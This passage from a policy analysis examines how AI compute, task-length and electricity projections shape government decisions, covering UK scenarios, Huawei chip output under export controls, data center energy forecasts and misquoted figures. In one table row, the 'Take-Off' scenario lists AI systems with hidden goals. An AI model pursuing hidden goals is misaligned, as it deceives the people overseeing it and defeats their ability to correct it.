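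McKinsey's sources for the public-sector projection include Epoch AI, chip specifications, expert interviews and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. The footnotes list them together, so readers can't tell how much of the projection comes from Epoch's data and how much from Aschenbrenner's expectations.

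Clifford's better argument for building public compute doesn't depend on any growth rate. He admits that nobody knows what AI will look like in a decade, and argues that underinvesting is much riskier than overinvesting. That would justify spending under a wide range of forecasts, but not choosing a 20-fold increase over a fivefold or 50-fold one.

Other governments have set goals without stating a growth rate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to win a race, a goal that doesn't depend on a particular rate. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, proposes "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, from December 2024, mainly sets out a budget of up to C$2 billion. The growth rate still affects whether these plans succeed. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold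 a year, a facility with 1% of it on opening day will have less than 0.03% three years later.

### Five futures from one set of trends

Scenarios let a government plan without choosing one growth rate. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with the science department and the AI Security Institute, describes five versions of 2030. It cites at least 14 works by Epoch AI or its staff and also uses METR's time horizons.

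The Government Office for Science first used the method in 2023, when it made an earlier set of scenarios with the help of more than 70 experts. It published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The staff chose five "critical uncertainties", which are important factors that are hard to predict, such as how capable AI becomes. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 the staff added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, rewrote the evidence and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

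The trend data matter most for capability. The staff describe how fast compute, training data and task length have grown, then consider what could slow or speed up that growth. For example, they cite Epoch both for continued growth in the stock of AI chips and for an argument that longer development times will slow compute growth.

| Scenario | AI compared with people in 2030 | What happens to progress | Main consequences |
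|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slows after 2028 as compute, data and current designs reach limits | Limited use, few job losses, mostly contained harms |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slows after 2028 as conflict disrupts chip supplies | Open-weight models nearly catch up, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Continues | An economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
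| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Continues | Many job losses, with profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Accelerates as AI automates AI research | Rapid growth, an arms race and AI systems with hidden goals |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier 2. That difference depends on who has the models, so a cybersecurity ministry with only a capability forecast would miss it.

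The Government Office for Science uses two growth rates for task length, so it isn't clear which trend "continues" refers to. Its introduction gives METR's figures of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which imply a doubling about every three months. Its evidence section gives the older doubling time of seven months. Starting from 12 hours, agents would reach month-long software tasks in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. The scenarios in which progress continues have AI doing work of that length in 2030, so they are more cautious than either trend. Their caution is defensible because they cover a much wider range of work than METR's tests and assume that errors are rare. The office's staff also say they didn't extrapolate from any single benchmark.

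The slow scenarios may already underestimate AI progress. They describe AI in 2030 as better than experts at software engineering, cybersecurity and optimization, but still limited at producing new insights. Only the middle scenarios add mathematics to the fields where AI outperforms experts. Six months after publication, Tao told Congress that AI had already solved many long-standing mathematical problems.

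Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, by contrast, argues that scaling will probably continue until 2030 and works out what that would require, including hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A treasury can use a projection like this directly in a budget. Scenarios are more useful for testing whether a plan would still work if the projection were wrong. The usefulness of Clifford's supercomputers, for example, might vary a lot between scenarios. British researchers could run models nearly as good as the best on them in Open Frontier, but in Take-Off the US government controls access to the best models, and extra chips in Bristol wouldn't give researchers that access.

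The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios and assumes no intervention by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies. Its one detailed example of how a department used the scenarios is an exercise by the health department, which assumed high AI capability and kept only the three scenarios that have it. The department reasoned that the question for health care was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may well be right, but it meant forecasting something the scenarios had left open. A hospital plan that relies on AI to replace staff would do worst if AI progress slowed, and the department had removed the scenarios in which that happens.

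These scenarios are also less independent of other forecasts than they look. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on them included Hamish Hobbs, who is listed first on the OECD's scenarios, and Sam Manning, who co-wrote the forecast of how many models would cross the EU's threshold. In Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations used Epoch, Stanford's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report for its own scenarios' expectations about scaling. The AI Index and the Safety Report also rely on Epoch.

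### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the effect depends partly on how many chips China can make itself. Most of the debate is about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, whose Ascend line competes with Nvidia's.

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) quotes him warning against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000. Its estimate includes chips that Huawei built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign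 parts, which may explain part of the difference.

Epoch estimates Huawei's output for 2026 from its supply of memory. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
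| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch then converts both totals to a common unit by dividing each chip's processing power by that of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

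Epoch notes that its total matches a press report of Huawei's own plans, but this is weak confirmation because half the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from such a report. How Huawei compares with Nvidia also depends on the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents but warns that they ignore memory and software. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2028, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's by processing power and 3.2% by memory bandwidth.

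An analyst who looked at processors instead of memory could expect far more chips. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, will soon have enough capacity that it no longer limits Ascend production. Epoch doesn't dispute this for the near term, but it expects Huawei to run out of memory first. Epoch's model uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese memory production, so the two conclusions aren't fully independent.

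### What would the estimates mean for chip sales?

A low estimate of Huawei's output strengthens the case for export controls, because it implies that China has a chip shortage that Nvidia could relieve but Huawei can't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes this argument. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and predicts that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If Huawei could supply the Chinese market, refusing to sell there would mostly cost Nvidia money.

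In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had US licenses to sell its H200 chip to China, but shipments then stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so by Epoch's estimate, 880,000 H200s would give China as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. If Huawei's output were a quarter as large, 220,000 would be enough.

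Licensing decisions take effect quickly because the world's stock of AI chips is mostly new. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is always less than a year old. Suppose China starts with 10% of the total, roughly Epoch's estimate, and gets only Huawei's chips for a year. Ignoring Google and other chipmakers, China's share would fall to between 5% and 6%. If Huawei made only a quarter of its estimated output, the share would fall to just under 4%. Cutting off imports would therefore greatly reduce China's share even if estimates of Huawei's output were four times too high. Smuggling or Chinese companies renting chips abroad would make a larger difference.

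Over a longer period, controls could help Huawei. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's, find faults in its software and help fix them. This cycle hasn't gone far yet. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Huawei may already be competitive on cost for running finished models. At Epoch AI's guessed price of $20,000, Huawei's best chip would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

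Kessler's testimony shows that officials gave Congress a production estimate, but it doesn't show that the Commerce Department based its licensing decisions on that estimate. The dispute also includes a legal question that doesn't depend on production. The Congressional Research Service said Congress could examine whether the government may take a share of the proceeds from licensed sales, because the Constitution forbids export taxes and a statute forbids fees for export licenses.

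### How far behind are open-weight models?

A capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival that matches it. Citing Epoch, the Government Office for Science puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at about three months. It considers this significant for the race between developers but "almost nothing" for how society adopts AI.

The same lag means a bigger difference in capability when progress is faster, so an official who tracked only the lag in months would miss the change. If task length doubled every seven months, a model three months behind the leader would manage tasks about a quarter shorter. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, its tasks would be about 44% shorter.

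The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters for export policy because anyone can download an open-weight model, so controlling the export of a weaker closed model achieves little. The AI Diffusion rule therefore exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, but they train on Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. A three-month lag is therefore little evidence about Huawei's chips, even if it might suggest that chip controls have failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia.

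## How do compute and electricity projections enter energy planning?

Power plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centers, so utilities and governments have to plan for AI's electricity demand before they can measure it. These planners depend less on Epoch AI than the officials who write compute thresholds do, because energy planning has long had its own forecasters. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) does research for the US Department of Energy, the International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit that works closely with utilities. Epoch's work still reaches planners through some of these forecasters. EPRI commissioned Epoch to help write *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), and Epoch lists the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* among notable mentions of its research.

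### Building a projection from the chips up

In its simplest form, a bottom-up projection multiplies five numbers:

electricity per year = chips × power per chip × average load × overhead × hours

Average load is the average power a chip draws over the year, as a share of its maximum. Overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Estimates for a whole country are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. Gigawatts (GW) measure power at one moment. A data center that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 TWh.

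For Berkeley Lab, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, use a detailed version of this calculation. They estimate the number of working AI chips from sales, assuming that each lasts five years, and add ordinary servers, storage and networks. Average load is harder to estimate because an idle server still draws power. If a busy server draws its full rated power, which simplifies their model slightly, then

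average load = utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

The example below covers ten million chips that answer users' requests. The number of chips and the power per chip are invented. Utilization (how busy the server is) and idle power (as a share of rated power) are Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, from their main case and a higher one.

| Input | Main case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
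| Chips | 10 million | 10 million |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 1.3 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Utilization | 20% | 30% |
| Idle power | 20% | 30% |
| Resulting average load | 36% | 51% |
| Overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Hours | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Electricity per year | 47 TWh | 66 TWh |

Raising two inputs by ten percentage points each increases the total by 42%. In Berkeley Lab's full model, which includes training and ordinary servers, the same changes raise US data centers' electricity use in 2030 by about 21%, from 649 TWh to 782 TWh.

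There is little evidence on how much power idle servers use or how busy servers are. Measurements at another national laboratory put idle power at 20%, but industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could reach 50% where servers have to respond quickly. Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition assumed that servers answering requests were 40% busy. Experts have since said the true figure is probably much lower, but there is still almost no measured data. The evidence on the largest uncertainty that Smith and colleagues tested therefore comes mostly from conversations with people in the industry.

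The number of chips is uncertain too. Berkeley Lab buys sales forecasts from market-research firms, and shipments for 2030 are as little as half the earlier number in the newer forecasts. Revenue forecasts rose over part of the same period because customers are buying fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. A planner who saw only the lower chip count could wrongly conclude that AI would need much less electricity.

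### Counting requests instead

A utility can also add up the power that data center developers have asked it to supply. This method requires no knowledge of chips, but it counts projects that will never be built. A developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project and keep the best offer, or apply before it has a customer. Suppose a developer plans one 500-megawatt (MW) data center and applies to three utilities. Together, the utilities count 1,500 MW. If the developer builds the data center and it uses half its connection on average, average demand is 250 MW, a sixth of the amount requested.

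Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of the capacity they reserve, because they need spare capacity for backup and maintenance. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that developers fill data centers with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

Ohio provides a rough measure of how many requests for power are speculative. In July 2025, the state's regulator approved a tariff that requires AEP Ohio's large new data center customers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the developers who withdrew may have taken real projects elsewhere, but many had evidently requested power because it cost them little to ask. Other states are adopting similar measures, though *Efforts to curb data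 center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the way utilities make profits complicates the effort. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to doubt a high forecast.

Project lists are still useful if the forecaster discounts them. For the low case in *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI (2026) assumes that by 2030 developers will finish most of the US projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all of both groups and 30% of early-stage projects. These cases give 380–790 TWh in 2030, or 9–17% of US electricity. EPRI warns that the power in project announcements isn't a forecast of near-term peak demand.

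### How the main projections compare

| Source | Date | Main evidence | What it covers | Estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Chip and server shipments | US data centers | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI | February 2026 | Projects under construction or planned | US data centers | 380–790 TWh |
| IEA | 2026 | Update of a 2025 projection | Data centers worldwide | 950 TWh |
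| EPRI, with Epoch AI | August 2025 | Growth in chips and investment | US AI data centers, peak power | 30–70 GW |

Berkeley Lab's main estimate is that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, and the middle case in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* is 13%. This agreement is stronger evidence than most agreement between AI forecasts, because Berkeley Lab counted chips and EPRI counted data center buildings. Both estimates would still be too high if investment in AI collapsed, because companies would cancel chip orders and data center construction.

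In 2025, the IEA projected that data centers in the United States would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh, although the methods are similar. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future chip and server shipments. If the IEA was right about the rest of the world and Berkeley Lab is right about the United States, data centers worldwide would use about 1,160 TWh in 2030, instead of the IEA's projected 950 TWh.

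The IEA projects less electricity use by data centers than Berkeley Lab does, but gives them a larger share of the growth in US electricity demand. The IEA attributes almost half of the growth to 2030 to data centers, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab attribute 33%. Berkeley Lab's share is lower because it takes total demand from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability and expects other uses of electricity to grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030.

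Epoch's work with EPRI adds a forecast for individual sites, which a national total can't give a local utility. The power needed for the largest training run grows as follows:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

Training compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, but the power it requires is growing about 2.6-fold, because each year hardware becomes about 1.42 times as efficient and training runs last about 1.15 times as long. Epoch and EPRI conclude that the largest training run will need 4–16 GW by 2030. xAI's cluster of about 150 MW in Memphis already drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. The forecast doesn't account for whether anyone could supply 16 GW, and developers may spread a training run over several sites.

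Epoch and EPRI's estimate of the power capacity of US AI data centers depends heavily on their assumption that the United States will have half of the worldwide total, which they projected using four methods. Epoch later estimated the US share of computing capacity at 72%, which would raise the US range from 30–70 GW to about 43–101 GW. In the paper's summary, Epoch and EPRI also warn that AI could use more than 5% of US generating capacity by 2030. Total US capacity is about 1,300 GW, so the paper's headline figure of 50 GW is less than 4%, and only the highest of the four estimates exceeds 5%.

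Converting annual energy use into grid capacity adds another large uncertainty, because the result depends on how much of their reserved capacity data centers use. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh a year is an average of 74 GW. Supplying it would require about 148 GW of grid connections if data centers used half of what they reserved, or 106 GW if they used 70%. The 42 GW difference is almost as large as Britain's peak demand.

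### How earlier projections have fared

Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition has matched newer estimates fairly well so far. Smith and colleagues now estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of that edition's range, and their new figure for 2028 is in the middle of it. Both comparisons are between estimates, since nobody has metered all the data centers. Smith and colleagues also made several changes that partly cancel out. They assumed lower utilization of AI servers but included more power-hungry chips and added custom chips such as Google's.

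Estimates of past data center electricity use also get revised. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives Congress Berkeley Lab's earlier figure for 2023, 176 TWh. The growth rate in the lab's new edition implies about 168 TWh for that year. The revision is small, but a legislator who compared the old 2023 figure with the new one for 2024 would see growth of 9% instead of 14%.

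In 2025, the IEA expected data centers worldwide to use about 945 TWh in 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, and it now expects 950 TWh. Data center consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the projection, although one year is a short test. EPRI, however, raised its US projections by about 60% between its 2024 and 2026 editions, mainly because developers had announced and started so many projects.

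### The internet scare of 1999–2000

Electricity planners have heard alarming forecasts about computers' power use before. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could be using half of the US grid's electricity within a decade. Mills estimated that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity. In February 2000, he presented his case to a House subcommittee that was considering what the internet meant for energy demand and the Kyoto climate agreement.

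Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab had already checked Mills's calculation and found the total about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its attached equipment needed about 1,000 watts, when a typical computer and monitor used closer to 150. Berkeley Lab researchers later estimated that office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing. Investors and politicians kept repeating Mills's figures, partly because California's power shortage of 2000–2001 seemed to confirm them.

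Mills's error is a good reason to check the power assumed for each device, the input he got most obviously wrong, but a weaker reason to expect today's projections to be too high. Berkeley Lab, whose researchers refuted Mills, now estimates that data centers use 4.7% of US electricity and will use more than twice that share by 2030. In a 2016 report, it underestimated growth, projecting that their consumption would rise only from about 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. In a news release on the report's 2024 edition, Berkeley Lab said that data centers' load had tripled over the past decade.

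### From projections to decisions

The *UK Compute Roadmap*, which the science department published in July 2025, said Britain would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data center capacity by 2030. At an average load of 60%, this capacity would use about 32 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of Britain's current electricity consumption. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that developers have proposed 140 British schemes that could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. If grid companies built for all of these schemes, they would build for about eight times the government's figure.

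The 6 GW figure is partly a forecast of what developers are likely to build and partly a goal based on what Britain would need to keep up in AI. Epoch may have influenced it through McKinsey's modeling for the department, but no published document links the 6 GW to an Epoch figure.

In the United States, the Department of Energy used outside projections in a July 2025 study of grid reliability. The department assumed 50 GW of new data center demand by 2030, choosing from a range of estimates that included Berkeley Lab's and EPRI's. It warned that blackouts could become far more common if old plants closed, which supported the administration's policy of keeping them open. But the department had already ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running in May, so its use of the projections is closer to what Weiss called political use than to a forecast deciding a policy.

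Forecasts have a more direct effect at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and the amount it buys depends on its forecast of peak demand. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that total to existing and expected data centers, so customers were paying partly for data centers that were not yet finished. A lower demand forecast would have reduced the amount PJM bought, so this is one of the few cases where a projection demonstrably affected the result.

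In *Maryland Lawmakers Urge Federal Regulators to Stop Shifting Data Center Costs*, Brown (2026) reports that Maryland lawmakers asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to block $1.6 billion in projected transmission costs driven by AI infrastructure.

For a utility with one very large customer, a national projection can matter much less than whether that customer completes its plans. In Louisiana, Meta is building a $50 billion data center that should eventually need 4,500 MW, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. In 2025, the state's regulator approved three gas plants to supply it. The utility, Entergy, now wants to buy another plant. InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TIME's reporting, says that analysts attribute the purchase mainly to Meta's project and that the purchase could add $8–13 to the average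 customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible.

### Can officials get the companies' data?

Company data would settle much of the uncertainty about idle power, utilization and duplicate requests, but officials have had trouble getting it. In December 2025, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and three data center companies about their effect on electricity bills (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role*, 2025). Members of the minority party generally can't issue subpoenas on their own, so the companies could decide how much to answer.

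*Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) reported on October 8, 2026, that senators' staff had accused major technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers. Several companies refused to give full figures for permanent jobs, and those that answered reported about one permanent job per megawatt. The staff also found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had regularly asked for nondisclosure agreements, which limited public scrutiny of electricity rates and tax deals. Microsoft and Amazon have said they will stop asking local governments for these agreements, but Google and Meta wouldn't agree to stop.

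The press accounts describe evidence from company replies and interviews with employees, but don't mention an outside tracker such as Epoch's. This only weakly suggests that the staff didn't use one. Epoch's satellite images and permits could have helped the staff check how much capacity a company was building, but not what it had agreed to pay for electricity.

State regulators may have some of the missing information. In March, Blumenthal (2026) asked Alabama's utility regulator for documents on nondisclosure agreements and other limits on publishing data centers' energy use. The federal Energy Information Administration also plans a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Its three pilot surveys were voluntary, and a company could take part by reporting on only one data center.

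### Who pays for a wrong forecast?

If a utility builds a power plant for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the plant. If it builds too little, the data center has to wait for power, and a shortage can raise everyone's prices, as it did at PJM. As a hypothetical example, suppose a one-gigawatt plant costs $2.5 billion and the utility recovers 10% of that each year from a million customers. If nobody needs the plant, each customer still pays $250 a year for it. If the utility doesn't build the plant and a finished data center is left without power, the data center's owner loses about $1.1 billion a year, applying the same 10% to Meta's cost of about $11 billion per gigawatt.

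A year of shortage is therefore more expensive than a year with a spare plant, but a shortage might last two years, while customers could pay for an unneeded plant for thirty. The risk of a plant going unneeded for that long depends on the region. Where other demand is growing, as NERC expects for the country as a whole, other customers will probably need the plant before long. The IEA notes that new demand can lower prices where a system has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. Planners can reduce the risks of both shortage and unneeded plants by connecting data centers sooner on condition that they use less power when the grid is short.

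The companies have the most to lose from a shortage and know their own plans best, which is a good argument for making them guarantee payment, as Ohio does. They have resisted going that far. In January 2026 they promised to pay their "fair share" of electricity costs, according to *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. But InternetUA reports that none of the seven would accept the principle that it should pay for all new infrastructure that wouldn't be needed without its data centers. They argued that other customers might also benefit from new plants and lines. Those customers sometimes do, but they are left with the risk that the benefit never comes.

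In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider making large electricity users pay the extra costs they cause. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, objected that the bill only told states to consider this, according to *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost Of AI* (International Business Times, 2026). *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) reports that the bill then fell short in the Senate.

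For now, who pays for new power plants depends largely on state regulators and contracts. Meta's contract with Entergy in Louisiana lasts 15 years, while gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. Other customers could therefore end up paying for the plants in the 2040s, long after any of these projections end.

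## How do official documents and speeches misread the data?

Mark Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use was wrong from the start. Other errors arise later, when someone misquotes a reasonable figure or an official relies on a poor source. These later errors fall into six types, and the table shows one published claim of each type beside its source. Most of the claims come from officials or from the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, but the clearest example of a scenario read as a prediction comes from a commentator.

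| Error | Published claim | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Sarah Breeden, Bank of England: task length was doubling about every seven months in 2019 | METR's average for 2019–2025 |
| Lost conditions | Safety Report: AI agents "can now reliably complete" some half-hour programming tasks | They succeed about 80% of the time, on well-specified tasks |
| Lost error range | Safety Report: training compute would grow roughly 3,000-fold by 2030 on the current trend | About 1,000- to 8,000-fold, using Epoch AI's interval |
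| Outdated figure | EU research commissioner: AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40% | Probably a study that its author's university had disowned |
| Scenario read as prediction | Commentator: *AI 2027* is a forecast that greatly overestimates AI | One possible future |
| Company opinion presented as consensus | European Commission president: "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 | Statements by three chief executives |

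### Seven months of what?

Breeden's error is small. If growth sped up after 2019, as METR's later figures suggest, then growth in 2019 was slower than the six-year average, so her comparison with 2024 understated the acceleration, if anything.

Confusing FLOP with FLOP per second can lead to much larger errors. The British government's target for its public supercomputers is 420 exaFLOPs, meaning 4.2 × 10^20 operations per second. The government used this common notation correctly, but a reader who mistook the figure for a total amount of compute and compared it with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would think the supercomputers fell short by a factor of about 24,000. At 40% utilization, they would perform 10^25 operations in less than 17 hours.

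Doubling times are easy to mix up because several unrelated ones happen to be the same. METR's original trend showed the length of tasks AI can do doubling every seven months. In January 2026, Epoch AI published the same doubling time for the world's AI computing capacity. In June, *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had also doubled every seven months since August 2024. An official who saw the first two figures together could easily conclude that doubling computing capacity doubles the length of tasks AI can do.

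The figures have since diverged. METR now puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months, while the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter takes about nine months to double. In 2023, by contrast, these additions grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. If the slower growth continues, the doubling time for the total stock of chips will eventually lengthen from seven months toward nine, because recent sales make up most of the stock. Epoch also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

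A document can also attach a warning to the wrong number. *Epoch AI*, a brief from the AI compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, attributes the estimate that world AI computing capacity doubles every seven months to databases that cover only 10–20% of the total. The Federal Reserve correctly put that warning beside a chart of computing clusters. The growth estimate comes from chip sales and companies' financial disclosures, as *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) notes. The brief's readers would wrongly conclude that Epoch had missed most of the world's AI chips.

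### What a time horizon doesn't measure

A time horizon is expressed as a length of time, but it doesn't measure how long an AI spends on a task. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) quoted the phrase in April, and METR (2026) recommended the magazine's article to its readers. When METR updated the chart in November, the magazine wrote that people had often misinterpreted the original because its measures were complex, according to Newsroom America.

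METR (2026) had listed the main mistakes that January, in a note by one of the original paper's main authors. One mistake is to think that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work by itself for 12 hours. The horizon is the amount of human labor the agent can replace with a 50% success rate, and when the agent succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a ten-hour day of two-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance of success at each task, it will complete all five only about 3% of the time.

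The note also warns against assuming that people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%, especially if reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to notice. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because even if the AI needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.

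Another mistake is to apply the horizon to all jobs. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a software horizon of just under five hours would then have a horizon of about three to seven minutes on those tasks. The shorter horizon would matter far more to a ministry that wanted to automate an office full of old programs that can only be used through the screen. Even within software, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether a model would succeed at it. The note's author can't explain why, since more expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

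The Safety Report's claim about half-hour tasks mentions programming, but press headlines can be less precise. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omits both the success rate and the type of task, although the rest of the article adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". Faisal and Newsroom America also give the original chart's doubling time as about four months. That was roughly the rate for the most recent models, while METR's main figure was seven months. Comparing the new figure of 3.6 months with four suggests hardly any change, and comparing it with seven suggests that progress has suddenly doubled its pace, but both comparisons are misleading because the figures cover different periods.

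### Lost ranges and old numbers

In its January note, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A week later, METR's revised measure put it at 5 hours 20 minutes. An official who kept quoting the old number would be making a much smaller mistake than one who left out the range. With a range this wide, it also makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

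Leaving out the range of a growth rate does more damage, because the error compounds. Epoch's 90% interval for growth in world AI computing capacity is 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. Over five years, that range becomes about 140-fold to 1,160-fold. The central estimate of 3.3-fold a year gives about 390-fold.

Quoting only the year from a forecast can leave out even more uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to METR's note, there is little data on its value, and changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

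The clearest official example of an outdated figure, though it doesn't involve a forecasting group, is a speech on September 25, 2025. In it, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business traced the figure to a 2024 preprint by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had reported a 39% increase among corporate scientists using AI. MIT had disowned the paper in May, saying it had no confidence in the data. A Commission spokesperson didn't deny that the preprint was the source but pointed to other studies, including a *Nature* article that doesn't mention AI's effect on patents.

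Naam makes a different mistake by treating a scenario as a forecast when he counts *AI 2027* among "influential AI forecasts". He finds that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show and 114 times as long as Google's. If the comparison is sound, it shows how far real work lags behind one scenario, but it doesn't test the probabilities that the scenario's authors publish separately. The British health department made a similar mistake when it planned only for the official scenarios with high AI capability.

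### How 4.4 became 44

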